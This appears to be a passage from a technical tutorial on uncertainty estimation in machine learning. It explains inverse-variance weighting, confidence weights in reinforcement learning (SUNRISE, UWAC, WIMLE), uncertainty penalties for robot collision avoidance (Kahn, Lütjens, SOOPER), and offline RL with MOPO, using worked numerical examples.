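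The rule depends on the errors being independent. If the laser's and sonar's errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the sonar would be zero. Both instruments must also be right on average. A laser that always read 2 metres too far would still get 80% of the weight if its readings varied as little as before, and the weighted average would be 1.6 metres too far, compared with 1 metre for a plain average.

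### Networks that predict their own noise

The robot knew the variance of each instrument, but a neural network usually has to estimate it. The standard method gives the network two outputs, a prediction μ and a variance σ², and trains both with one loss:

loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

Here y is the measured value. Raising σ² shrinks the second term but increases the first, so the network can't lower its loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere. If the prediction is off by 2, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 2.00, a variance of 4 gives 1.19 and a variance of 16 gives 1.51. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the square of the error, which is 4 here.

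Training corrects μ in proportion to (y − μ)/σ², so this loss automatically weights each example by the inverse of its estimated variance. Kendall and Gal considered this an advantage, because the network can learn to ignore outliers. But an error may be large either because the measurement is noisy or because the network hasn't learned the pattern yet, and the loss treats both cases the same way.

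Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple sine wave in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022). The wave had an amplitude of 0.4, and the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01. A network trained on squared error fitted the wave after 100,000 updates, but one trained on the loss above still fitted part of it badly after 10 million.

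The network first learned the best straight line through the wave and predicted a variance large enough to match its errors. When it began to fit one part of the wave better, it predicted a lower variance there, which gave that part more weight in training. The other parts then had less and less influence, although they needed the most correction.

Suppose one point has an error of 0.01, another has an error of 0.4, and the predicted variance matches the squared error at both. Training on squared error would correct the badly fitted point 40 times as strongly as the well-fitted one. Dividing by the variance changes the corrections to 1/0.01 = 100 for the well-fitted point and 1/0.4 = 2.5 for the badly fitted one, so training now corrects the well-fitted point 40 times as strongly. In the sine-wave experiment, the weights had the same effect as cutting the chance of sampling a point in the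 worst region from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

Seitzer and colleagues trained a network to predict how an object slides when an agent acts on it. The network predicted high uncertainty for a fraction of the examples, so they had little effect on its training. These were the most important examples, because they captured the non-trivial physical interactions.

Their fix multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β), where β is a number between 0 and 1. The program treats this factor as a constant when it computes the corrections, so the network can't reduce its loss by changing the factor. The correction to μ becomes proportional to (y − μ)/σ^(2−2β). Setting β to 0 gives the original loss, and setting it to 1 gives μ the same correction as squared error would. At β = 0.5, which Seitzer and colleagues recommend as a starting point, the two points above get corrections of equal size.

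The table gives the prediction error (root mean squared error), averaged over five runs, for the sliding object and for a simulated robot arm that picks things up.

| Training loss | Sliding object | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Original, β = 0 | 0.0192 | 0.00163 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.0064 | 0.00096 |
| β = 1 | 0.0074 | 0.00102 |
| Squared error | 0.0068 | 0.00103 |

Compared with the original loss, β = 0.5 reduced the error by two-thirds on one task and by 41% on the other. But squared error, which uses no weights, did nearly as well. On 12 standard regression datasets, squared error was always either the most accurate method or statistically indistinguishable from it. The same was true of β = 0.5 on seven datasets and of the original loss on five. The repair therefore seems to work mostly by undoing harm from the weights. Its main advantage over squared error is that the network also learns to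 estimate the variance.

### Weights for value learning

In reinforcement learning, the training target for a Q-function is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the agent's next action, so the target is partly another estimate. A confidence weight w multiplies the squared difference between the target and the current estimate:

loss = w × [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²

In an earlier example, an overestimated next state raised a Q-value from 10 to 10.7, when an accurate target would have lowered it. With a weight of 0.5, the Q-value would have risen only to 10.35. The weight makes a single bad update less harmful, but it doesn't correct the target.

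Inverse-variance weighting is harder to justify here than for the laser and sonar. Targets computed by the same network are affected by the same mistakes, so their errors aren't independent. The targets also tend to be too high, because the agent chooses the next action with the highest estimated value. Researchers have tried several weighting functions, which all fall as uncertainty rises but at very different rates.

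Lee, Laskin and colleagues (2021), in *SUNRISE*, train five agents together and measure the standard deviation σ of their Q-values for the next state and action. The weight is

w = 1/(1 + exp(Tσ)) + 0.5

where T is a positive constant that sets how quickly the weight falls. The weight is 1 when the agents agree perfectly and approaches 0.5 as they diverge, so even the most doubtful target keeps at least half its influence. Lee and colleagues chose this minimum because it kept training stable.

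UWAC is a method for learning from a fixed dataset of recorded experience. Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, run the Q-function 100 times with dropout switched on and use the variance of the results:

w = β/σ²

Here β is a scaling constant, unrelated to the β in Seitzer and colleagues' repair. Wu and colleagues cap 1/σ² at 1.5 but set no minimum above zero, so a very uncertain target can lose almost all its influence. They also apply the weight when they train the policy.

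WIMLE, the method of Aghabozorgi and colleagues, trains seven world models, which are networks that predict the next state and reward, and uses them to simulate extra experience for the agent. Each world model makes several predictions for every simulated step, and σ is the standard deviation across all the models' predictions, averaged over the reward and every part of the state. Each simulated step gets a weight of 1/(σ + 1), as in the delivery-robot example, while real experience always has a weight of 1. Errors build up as a simulation goes on, so later steps tend to get less weight.

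The table compares the three weights, taking T and β as 1.

| σ | SUNRISE | UWAC | WIMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the weight falls by a factor of 1.8 in SUNRISE, 7 in WIMLE and 150 in UWAC. The σ in WIMLE measures uncertainty about the next state and reward, whereas in the other two methods it measures uncertainty about the next state's value. WIMLE's σ can therefore be large when it is hard to predict where a robot's left arm will end up, even if the arm's position doesn't affect the reward.

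Aghabozorgi and colleagues justify their weight with a classical theorem. If the Q-function is a weighted sum of known features, and the targets have independent errors that average zero, then weights of 1/σ² give the least variable estimates of any linear, unbiased method. But their weight varies much less with σ than 1/σ² does, and their Q-function is a neural network. The theorem therefore supports giving uncertain targets less weight, but it doesn't show that their formula is the best.

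*Regularization and Variance-Weighted Regression Achieves Minimax Optimality in Linear MDPs* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2023) proves a stronger result for problems in which known features describe both the rewards and the movement between states. It assumes that the learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state. Under this assumption, ordinary least squares can need more samples than necessary, while weighting by the variance of the next state's value needs close to the theoretical minimum if the required accuracy is high enough. The best earlier guarantee required about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples, which is 100 times as many when γ is 0.99.

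The variance in this theorem comes from chance in the environment, such as whether a wheel slips. Disagreement among SUNRISE's agents mainly reflects a lack of training data, so the theorem doesn't directly justify SUNRISE's weight.

### Separating the weight from the rest of the method

SUNRISE improved on a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, on all five simulated robots in one benchmark. After 200,000 steps, averaged over ten runs, SUNRISE scored 2,643 on Hopper and 1,927 on SlimHumanoid, compared with 1,781 and 1,372 for soft actor-critic. The score barely changed on Cheetah, from 4,474 to 4,502. It rose from 300 to 1,237 on Walker, but the standard deviation between runs was about as large as the gain.

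SUNRISE also trains five agents instead of one and rewards exploration, so the weight may not be the only reason for its results. To isolate the weight's effect, Lee and colleagues added random noise to the training rewards and ran SUNRISE with and without the weight. The weight made learning faster and raised the final scores, especially for the more complex robots.

They then increased the noise and replaced the weights with random numbers between 0.5 and 1. Over ten runs on SlimHumanoid, the agent did worse with random weights. Random weights also shrink the updates but carry no information about which targets to trust, so the uncertainty estimate itself seems to have helped. Both tests used artificially noisy rewards, so we can't tell how much of the improvement on the ordinary benchmark came from the weighting.

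Wu and colleagues compared UWAC with BEAR, the method they built it on, which keeps the agent's actions close to those in the dataset. They used recordings of people controlling a simulated hand. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. UWAC raised the score for twirling a pen from −1 to 65 and for opening a door from −0.3 to 10.7. It still almost always failed to pick up and move a ball, scoring 0.5. BEAR often improved early in training and then deteriorated as its Q-values rose far above the rewards it earned. UWAC's Q-values stayed reasonable.

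UWAC also adds dropout and spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the Q-function can change between similar inputs. When Wu and colleagues kept both additions but removed the weight, the method did worse than BEAR, which is good evidence that the weight was responsible for the improvement. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the variance made no significant difference, so the exact formula doesn't seem to matter much.

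However, the Q-values' variance can grow as the values themselves explode, and the weight then slows down training as a whole. A lower learning rate might have had some of the same effect, but the ablations, which remove or replace one part of a method at a time, didn't include that comparison.

WIMLE did especially well on a group of difficult tasks in which simulated dogs and humanoids learn to move. After 500,000 steps, it scored 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.60 for the best competing method. After a million steps, the scores were closer, at 0.90 and 0.86. On a separate humanoid benchmark, WIMLE solved 8 of 14 tasks, while the two strongest competitors solved 5 and 4.

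WIMLE's new world model could explain some of this. An ordinary world model predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If a robot's foot may slip left or right, the average is a foot that stays in place, which never happens. WIMLE's model also takes random noise as an input, so it can predict several different outcomes for the same action. For each recorded step, training generates several predictions and corrects only the one closest to what happened, so the model can predict a slip to either side instead of the average.

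Aghabozorgi and colleagues tested the weights and the world model separately on one task, teaching a humanoid to run. With every weight set to 1, the humanoid learned more slowly, and early on it could do worse than with no simulated experience. Keeping the weights but using an ordinary world model also made the results much worse. Both parts therefore matter on this task, but the tests don't show how much each contributed on the other 39 tasks.

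Part of the weights' benefit may also come simply from making the agent rely more on real experience, since simulated experience always gets a weight of at most 1. Giving every simulated step a weight of 0.5 would do this too, without estimating uncertainty. Aghabozorgi and colleagues compared their weights only with weights of 1, so their test can't separate this effect from the benefit of weighting by uncertainty.

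Kitamura and colleagues ran a more direct comparison on simplified Atari games. They trained a second network to estimate the variance of each target, then ran two standard algorithms with and without the resulting weights, keeping the main networks and the exploration rule the same. Over five runs, weighting the targets improved scores in almost all the games.

Accurate variance estimates mattered in tests on small artificial problems where the ideal weights could be computed. With those weights, the learner came very close to the best possible policy. It did worse with weights estimated from 5,000 samples for each state and action tested.

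Weighting by estimated variance can also speed up learning without improving the final result. *Stable deep reinforcement learning method by predicting uncertainty in rewards* (Suzuki and Ogata, 2021) trained a network to predict the variance of its rewards and divided its errors by that variance. On three Atari games, the network learned faster than the original but reached about the same top score. This happened even with no noise added to the rewards. The paper suggests that ordinary game rewards are already uncertain, but predicting the variance may also have helped the network learn useful features.

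### Why a weight doesn't make an agent cautious

Positive weights don't change the ideal Q-function if they depend only on the current state and action, and the proof by Aghabozorgi and colleagues shows why. Consider one state s and one action a. The target y varies because the same action can have different outcomes, but the weight w(s, a) is the same for all of them. For an estimate q, the average loss is

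average of w(s, a) × (y − q)² = w(s, a) × average of (y − q)²

The weight multiplies the whole loss, so the loss is still smallest when q is the average of y. If targets of 2 and 10 are equally likely, the best estimate is 6, whether the weight is 1 or 0.1.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a Q-function that can take any value for each state and action. A real network may fit low-weight situations badly, as happened with the sine wave.

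The proof also doesn't fully cover WIMLE, which gives real and simulated experience different weights. Suppose the real targets for an action average 4, but a faulty world model produces simulated targets that average 8. With equal amounts of each, the unweighted estimate is 6. Giving the simulated targets a weight of 0.5 lowers it to (4 + 0.5 × 8)/1.5, or about 5.3. The weight changes the solution, bringing it closer to the real average of 4.

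When the proof does apply, the weight can make learning steadier, but it doesn't make the agent prefer safer actions. For the delivery robot at dusk, going straight was worth 4 on average and the detour was worth 3. Giving less weight to uncertain experience of the straight route would make that route's estimated value change more slowly, but the estimate would still settle at 4. The robot would still go straight, whereas the uncertainty penalty made it take the detour.

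SUNRISE gives less weight to targets when its agents disagree, but during training it also uses the same disagreement to favour uncertain actions. It chooses the action with the highest average Q-value plus a multiple of σ, so that the agents gather experience where they disagree.

In *HypEMBER*, Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues (2026) reuse SUNRISE's weight but add a separate rule to make the trained agent cautious. The agent chooses the action whose average Q-value minus a multiple of σ is highest. They trained agents without noise to stabilize a chaotic simulated system, then added up to 40% noise to the sensor readings, to the agent's information about the system's physics, or to both. The cautious rule helped when the sensors were noisy, but not when only the physics information was.

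### How a weight can hide a rare disaster

SUNRISE and UWAC base their weights on the next state and action, so different outcomes of the same action can have different weights. The proof therefore doesn't apply to them, and the weights can change the answer even with unlimited data.

Suppose an action leads to a familiar state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a rarely seen state worth −50 with probability 0.1. The action's true value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The networks agree about the familiar state, so it gets a weight of 1. They disagree about the rare one because they have seen few examples of it, so it gets a weight of 0.5. The Q-value that minimizes the weighted loss is

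(0.9 × 1 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.5 × (−50)) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 6.5 / 0.95 ≈ 6.8

If a safe alternative is worth 5, the agent should choose it, but these weights make the risky action look better. Down-weighting uncertain outcomes can therefore hide a rare disaster, even when the agent's estimate of the disaster is correct. The numbers are invented for illustration.

When the familiar state has full weight, SUNRISE can reduce the rare state's weight by half at most. UWAC can reduce it much further. If the rare state's weight were 0.01, the estimate would be 9.9, nearly what it would be if the disaster had never happened.

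The same effect can be useful when the uncertain value is wrong. Suppose the rare state is really worth 10, but the network estimates it at 200. Without weights, the action's value would be estimated at 29 instead of 10. With a weight of 0.01 on the rare state, the estimate would be 10.2. Wu and colleagues designed UWAC to prevent this kind of error, since overestimated values can grow unchecked when an agent learns only from recorded data. But σ measures only how much the estimates vary, so it can't be used to tell an overestimated value from a real disaster.

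More experience can correct the bias if the agent is still exploring. As it visits the rare state more often, the networks' estimates should converge and the weight should return to 1. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but a real robot might have to crash repeatedly. An agent learning from a fixed dataset can't collect the missing experience.

The robot benchmarks are unlikely to reveal this problem. Their simulated physics is essentially deterministic, so the same action in the same state leads to the same next state, and no action can usually go well but occasionally end in disaster. Good scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a next-state weight is safe when outcomes are random.

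Giving every outcome of an action the same weight avoids the bias. Kitamura and colleagues do this by estimating the variance from the current state and action alone. In the example, the possible outcomes have a variance of 324, so the familiar outcome and the disaster would get the same low weight, and the estimate would settle at the true value of 4.

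## Adding a cost for uncertainty when a robot learns to avoid collisions

An uncertainty penalty can make a robot prefer safer actions, which a confidence weight doesn't do. The penalty is especially useful during training, because a robot that learns from experience has to hit some things before it can predict collisions. It learns much the same from a gentle bump as from a fast crash, with far less damage. Kahn and colleagues therefore trained drones and a model car to move slowly when their collision predictions were uncertain and to speed up as the predictions improved.

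### A cost that depends on speed and doubt

The collision predictor is a small neural network. Its inputs are a camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and its output is a raw score f. The logistic function L turns the score into a probability that the robot will hit something while carrying out the plan:

L(f) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

A score of −3 gives a probability of 0.05, 0 gives 0.5 and 3 gives 0.95. To estimate the uncertainty, Kahn and colleagues train several networks on resampled data and run each one many times with dropout switched on. The robot then uses a cautious probability, which rises when the scores disagree:

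P = L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f)

The engineer chooses λ, and setting it to zero turns the penalty off. The robot multiplies P by a collision cost proportional to the square of its speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the collision cost. It adds the result to the cost of doing its task badly, such as flying too slowly.

Suppose a drone should fly at 1.6 metres per second, the task cost is the squared difference from that speed, and the collision weight is 10. The total cost at speed v is

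cost = (v − 1.6)² + 10 × P × v²

If P is the same at every speed, the cost is lowest at v = 1.6/(1 + 10P). The table shows the best speed when the mean score is −3 and λ is 2.

| Standard deviation of the scores | Cautious probability P | Best speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The average prediction is the same in every row, and only the disagreement slows the drone down. (In the real system P also depends on the planned speed, because the plan is one of the network's inputs.)

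Kahn and colleagues measure the networks' disagreement before applying the logistic function because the function shrinks differences between scores when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Suppose one network gives a score of −10 and another gives −4. The mean is −7 and the standard deviation is 3, so with λ = 2 the cautious probability is L(−1), or 27%. Converting the scores to probabilities first gives 0.005% and 1.8%, and adding twice their standard deviation to their mean gives only 2.7%. The robot could then treat the way as clear even though the networks disagree strongly.

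The robot has no separate safety controller. At each step, the planner calculates the cost of a fixed set of possible movements, carries out the first part of the one with the lowest cost, and plans again. After each round of trips, the networks train on all the data so far, including any new collisions. As their predictions for familiar scenes converge, the penalty shrinks and the planner can choose higher speeds.

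### Results on drones and a model car

The first tests used a simulated drone that had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 metres per second, guided by a camera image of 16 by 16 pixels. Kahn and colleagues used 50 resampled networks and ran 20 rounds of 20 flights, repeating each experiment with five random seeds. Without the penalty, the drone eventually flew at close to the target speed but had fast collisions during training. The penalty reduced both the number of collisions and their speed. A larger λ also slowed learning, and with the largest values the drone never reached its best performance.

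They then trained a real drone, a Parrot Bebop 2, to fly around a single obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. It had to make decisions in real time, so they reduced the ensemble to five networks. Training started from six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. Over five repetitions, the drone had substantially fewer collisions with λ = 2 than with no penalty, especially at higher speeds. With the penalty, however, it took longer to approach the target speed, and its final performance was worse. The pilot took over when a crash seemed imminent, and each takeover counted as a collision, so the results depend partly on the pilot's judgement.

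The model car was allowed to crash at full speed, with switches on its front to detect the impact. It learned from scratch in about 15 minutes of driving. With the uncertainty penalty set to λ = 1, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than without the penalty, and it reached about the same speeds. Both versions finished almost 70% of their trips without a collision. However, Kahn and colleagues ran each version only twice, so the 13% difference could easily be chance.

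### Was it the estimate or just the slowness?

Kahn and colleagues used the simulator to check whether the drone was safer only because it flew more slowly. They replaced the uncertainty term with a constant:

P = L(mean of f + constant)

In the example above, a constant of 1 would slow the drone to 0.73 metres per second on every path with a mean score of −3. The uncertainty penalty slows it that much only when the standard deviation is 0.5, and lets it fly faster when the networks agree more closely. If the penalty worked only by slowing the drone, a suitable constant should have worked equally well.

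Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 didn't reduce the danger of collisions, and they made the drone worse at its task. A constant of 100 made it much safer but also much worse at flying forward. None of the four balanced safety and speed nearly as well as the uncertainty penalty did. This is good evidence that the uncertainty estimate carried useful information about where to slow down.

However, Kahn and colleagues tested no constants between 10 and 100, the range that may be most likely to give a good compromise. If mean scores were near −3, adding 10 would have raised P to 0.999 and made the drone fly very slowly. It didn't, so many scores were probably far below −3. They also didn't repeat the control on the real drone or the car, so those experiments show only that the penalty was better than no penalty.

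A second control set λ to zero and increased the collision weight instead. This didn't make training safer either, probably because a larger weight can't correct an overconfident prediction. If the networks' mean score for an unfamiliar obstacle is −7, the predicted probability of a collision is 0.0009. Increasing the weight tenfold affects the cost only as much as raising that probability to 0.009. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3, the uncertainty penalty raises the probability to 0.27.

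*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) also found that larger collision penalties are unreliable, although it didn't estimate uncertainty. It trained an agent to avoid pillars and increased the penalty for hitting one by factors of 25 and 50. Over ten seeds for each penalty, the agent's distance from the pillars changed only partially and inconsistently. A reward that pushed the agent away before it touched a pillar produced a safety margin in every seed.

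### Steering away from unfamiliar pedestrians

Slowing down is not always safe. A car that brakes on a motorway because it is unsure what lies ahead may be hit from behind. For this reason, Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, removed speed from the penalty. Their simulated vehicle chooses among 11 headings by minimizing

cost = 200 × variance of P + 25 × mean of P + 2 × time to goal

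where P is the predicted probability of hitting a pedestrian. Five networks each make 20 predictions with dropout on, which takes 32 milliseconds in total.

Suppose a direct path takes 5 seconds and a wider one takes 7, and both have a 10% average collision probability. If the variance is 0.05 on the direct path and 0.01 on the wider one, the costs are 22.5 and 18.5, so the vehicle takes the wider path and avoids the uncertain area instead of passing through it slowly. Without the variance term, the costs would be 12.5 and 16.5, and the vehicle would take the direct path.

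Lütjens and colleagues trained the vehicle with simulated pedestrians who cooperate to avoid collisions, and tested it with four kinds of faulty observation that it had never encountered. The table shows the variance of the collision predictions, summed over all 11 headings, and how often the vehicle collided compared with one trained without the variance term.

| Test | Total variance | Collisions with the penalty |
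|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | About the same |
| Noise added to position and velocity | 0.82 | Fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| 20% of observations dropped | 1.93 | About the same |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

The uncertainty estimate detected all four faults, and the cautious vehicle had fewer collisions in three of them. When observations were dropped, the variance rose to more than five times its normal level, but the cautious vehicle had no advantage in collisions. Hiding the position raised the variance nearly to the highest possible total, about 2.75, so the vehicle must have been uncertain about almost every heading.

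The experiment also had no equivalent of the constant-penalty control. The comparison vehicle differed in training as well, because the variance term had initially encouraged the cautious vehicle to explore. Both did equally well under familiar conditions, but exploration could still have made the cautious vehicle more robust.

In the most realistic test, Lütjens and colleagues replaced the cooperative pedestrians with ones who made no effort to avoid the vehicle, but the uncertainty didn't rise significantly. The penalty can't protect against a danger that doesn't raise the uncertainty. Cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when they are far away, so the networks' inputs may not have been unusual. Dropout also tends to understate uncertainty, which may be another reason.

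A robot that relies on camera images can also be uncertain when it doesn't need to be, since many unfamiliar things are harmless. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018) points out that an unfamiliar obstacle should make a ground robot less certain, but a new wall colour shouldn't. Its method maps each new image to a range of possible images resembling the training data, then predicts collisions from those. The method improved the trade-off between avoiding crashes and letting the robot drive itself when tested with four different uncertainty estimates.

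### The reward given up

An uncertainty penalty can also keep an agent out of places that are unfamiliar but safe. Radic Webster and Flach (2021) tested this in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They removed all the data in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side, then trained an ensemble of four networks to predict the cart's movements.

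The planner uses the networks to simulate 200 possible sequences of ten actions. It gives each sequence the score

score = predicted reward − β × disagreement about the predicted states

The planner then generates new sequences similar to the best 30% and repeats this process five times. Predictions become less certain the further ahead they go, so the planner divides the disagreement at each step by its usual size at that step. Otherwise, it would mostly penalize distant predictions, even in familiar territory.

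With the penalty, the pole spent less time in the region missing from the data, although the planner had no rule against entering it. The agent also earned less reward, and β controlled the tradeoff. A second test measured the same two quantities for a swinging pendulum, with a range of angles missing from the data. Each test used only three random seeds.

Nothing about the missing region made it dangerous. A pole leaning 7 degrees to one side is no more likely to fall than one leaning 7 degrees to the other, so the agent gave up reward to avoid a harmless gap in its data. The networks didn't learn during these tests, so the agent could never find this out. (Agents that learn from fixed data face the same problem when their designers subtract uncertainty from the rewards in a learned simulator.)

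### How can a cautious robot learn about the unknown?

Caution can keep a robot from collecting the data it needs to reduce its uncertainty. If it avoids a corridor because its predictions there are uncertain, it collects no data from the corridor and the predictions stay uncertain.

The speed-dependent cost partly avoids this trap. In the worked example, the best speed never falls below about 0.15 metres per second, however uncertain the drone is, so it can move slowly into an unfamiliar corridor and learn from gentle collisions. But the method doesn't make the drone look for a better route. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this may be why the real drone performed worse with the penalty, although its uncertainty estimates may also have been too pessimistic.

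Lütjens and colleagues' penalty doesn't depend on speed, so moving slowly doesn't reduce it. Instead, they change its weight during training, from −50,000 at the start to 200 at the end. A negative weight rewards uncertainty, so the vehicle first seeks out unfamiliar situations and later avoids them. In a difficult test with an obstacle close to the starting point, 80% of runs ended in a collision when the weight was constant. With the rising weight, the vehicle learned to collide less often. When the obstacle was further away, the vehicle learned to avoid almost all collisions with either weighting.

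Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-based Value Expansion*, adjust caution for each state and action. Their agent subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from its value estimates, and the multiple depends on how well its world model predicted the next state:

multiple = max(0, α × (1 − squared prediction error / Z))

With α = 2 and Z = 4, the multiple is 0 when the squared error is 4 or more and 1.5 when the squared error is 1, so the agent becomes cautious only after its model has learned to predict well.

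Both approaches make the agent take the most risk when it is most uncertain. This is acceptable in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, but Kahn and colleagues were trying to prevent it on real robots.

More recent methods limit risk during exploration. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) combines an aversion to epistemic uncertainty with a range of allowed actions that gradually widens. With this method, a small rally car learned to drive fast off-road with far fewer safety violations during training. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) trains a separate policy to reach states that a humanoid robot is very uncertain about, while avoiding states it is confident it couldn't recover from. The robot can still enter dangerous states that it hasn't yet learned are dangerous.

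*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a separate policy to collect data. It evaluates rewards at the high end of their plausible range and safety costs at the low end. This counteracts excessive caution, but if the true safety cost is higher than assumed, the agent may exceed its safety limit while exploring.

### Cautious on the track, curious in the simulator

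In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) treat uncertainty as a cost on the real robot and as a bonus in a learned simulator. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a safe but mediocre policy obtained from an ordinary simulator or recorded data. The robot then learns a better policy without exceeding a fixed limit on the total safety cost of each run.

Before each action, the robot forecasts what the run's total safety cost would be if it took that action and then switched to the safe policy. Leaving out the discounting of later costs, the forecast is

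forecast = cost so far + expected future cost + λ × expected future uncertainty

The uncertainty is the disagreement among an ensemble of networks that predict the robot's movements. If the forecast is below the limit, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, it falls back on the safe policy.

Suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the expected future cost is 3, with λ = 2. If the expected uncertainty is 2, the forecast is 4 + 3 + 2 × 2 = 11, so the safe policy takes over. If more data reduces the uncertainty to 1, the forecast falls to 9, so the robot can try the action.

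Between runs, the robot trains its new policy in a simulator built from the same ensemble, which now adds a bonus for uncertainty. If a familiar route has a reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and another route has a reward of 7 and an uncertainty of 2, a bonus of 1 per unit of uncertainty raises their values to 8.5 and 9. The robot therefore plans to take the second route, but the forecast limits how far it can go on the real track.

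A simulated run ends when the safe policy would have taken over. The new policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the safe policy would have collected from that point. This encourages the new policy to find routes that collect more reward without triggering a takeover. When Wendl and colleagues removed this feature in two simulated tasks, the agent continued to incur high costs.

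They tested SOOPER on a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car received 60 commands a second, and delays in its controls and in the motion-tracking system made it hard to drive. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, as Kahn and colleagues' collision cost does. Across five random seeds, the car stayed within the safety limit throughout training and by the end earned about twice as much reward as it had with the original policy. SOOPER also improved the car's driving safely when the original policy was learned from about ten minutes of recorded driving.

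Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within the limit with high probability if the original policy is safe and the model's uncertainty is well calibrated. An ensemble of neural networks isn't guaranteed to be well calibrated, so the proof doesn't show whether the real car is safe. In a simulated balancing task, a larger uncertainty penalty made the agent stay within the limit more reliably but reduced its reward. An intermediate exploration bonus worked best, because the agent missed safe options when the bonus was too small and wasted time exploring when it was too large.

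The choice of fallback also affected learning speed. In a simulated navigation task, a rival method that braked as its fallback stayed within the safety limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER, whose fallback continued towards the goal. SOOPER's success therefore comes partly from a good safe policy, as well as from estimating uncertainty.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested the role of uncertainty more directly on the same kind of car. Their method requires a policy to stay within the safety limit according to each of five networks, and has no penalty to tune. If the limit is 15 and the networks predict costs of 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20, the prediction of 20 rules the policy out, even though the average is 10. The method also requires each policy to visit states whose total uncertainty reaches a minimum, so the car explores only when the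 policy that looks best would teach it too little.

Before training on the track, the full method and a comparison version learned from the same 25,000 recorded steps of safe driving. The comparison version applied the limit only to the average prediction. Over 75 runs with each of three random seeds, the full method stayed within the limit and improved on the original policy, while the comparison version had higher collision costs. Taking the networks' disagreement into account therefore made the car safer, but a stricter limit on the average prediction might have done the same. Neither hardware study tested this.

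## Penalising uncertainty when learning from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings, such as logs of people driving, without trying anything itself. This avoids the damage that trial and error can do on a road or in a hospital. But the agent can't test whether it has overestimated an action, whereas SOOPER's car could check its predictions on the track after every round of learning.

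Suppose a state offers ten actions that are all worth 5, but the data contain only one of them. The network's estimates for the other nine range from 1 to 9, and the agent picks the action estimated at 9. If it could try that action, it would receive 5 and lower the estimate. With fixed data the estimate is never corrected, so training steers the policy towards the actions the network overestimates most. UWAC, described earlier, gives such uncertain estimates less weight, whereas an uncertainty penalty lowers the estimates themselves.

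### MOPO: a learned simulator with a penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use the recordings to build a simulator and train the agent inside it. The simulator is an ensemble of networks. Given a state and an action, each network predicts the next state and the reward, along with a variance. The agent starts from a recorded state and acts in the simulator for a few steps. At each step, the program subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

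penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the simulator's error, and λ sets its weight. Soft actor-critic then trains the policy on these simulated steps, mixed with a small share of recorded ones. The simulator never improves, because no new data comes in.

As with the delivery robot, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, so a MOPO agent can leave familiar states when the simulator predicts a big gain elsewhere. MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year, works more like a confidence gate, because it ends the simulated run with a bad reward as soon as the uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that a penalty is more flexible, because the agent can take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states.

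### What the guarantee assumes

Yu and colleagues prove that the trained policy can't be much worse than any alternative policy π that stays where the simulator is reliable:

real return of the trained policy ≥ real return of π − 2λ × E(π)

E(π) is the total uncertainty that π encounters in the simulator, with later steps discounted. The proof requires that u is never smaller than the simulator's true error and that λ is large enough to convert this error into lost reward. A policy's simulated return then differs from its real return by at most λE(π). Subtracting the penalty, which adds up to λE(π), therefore gives a figure no higher than the real return.

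Training picks the policy with the highest penalized return, so that policy's real return is at least as high as the penalized return of π. The penalized return of π can be lower than its real return by up to 2λE(π), because the simulator may underestimate the return by up to λE(π) and the penalty subtracts another λE(π).

Suppose the people in the recordings earn a reward of 60, and their total penalty is only 5 because the simulator was trained on everything they do. The best possible policy earns 100, but its total penalty is 30. The theorem guarantees the trained policy at least 60 − 2 × 5 = 50 when compared with the people, and at least 100 − 2 × 30 = 40 when compared with the best policy, so it earns at least 50. It should therefore do nearly as well as the people in the recordings, and it may do better.

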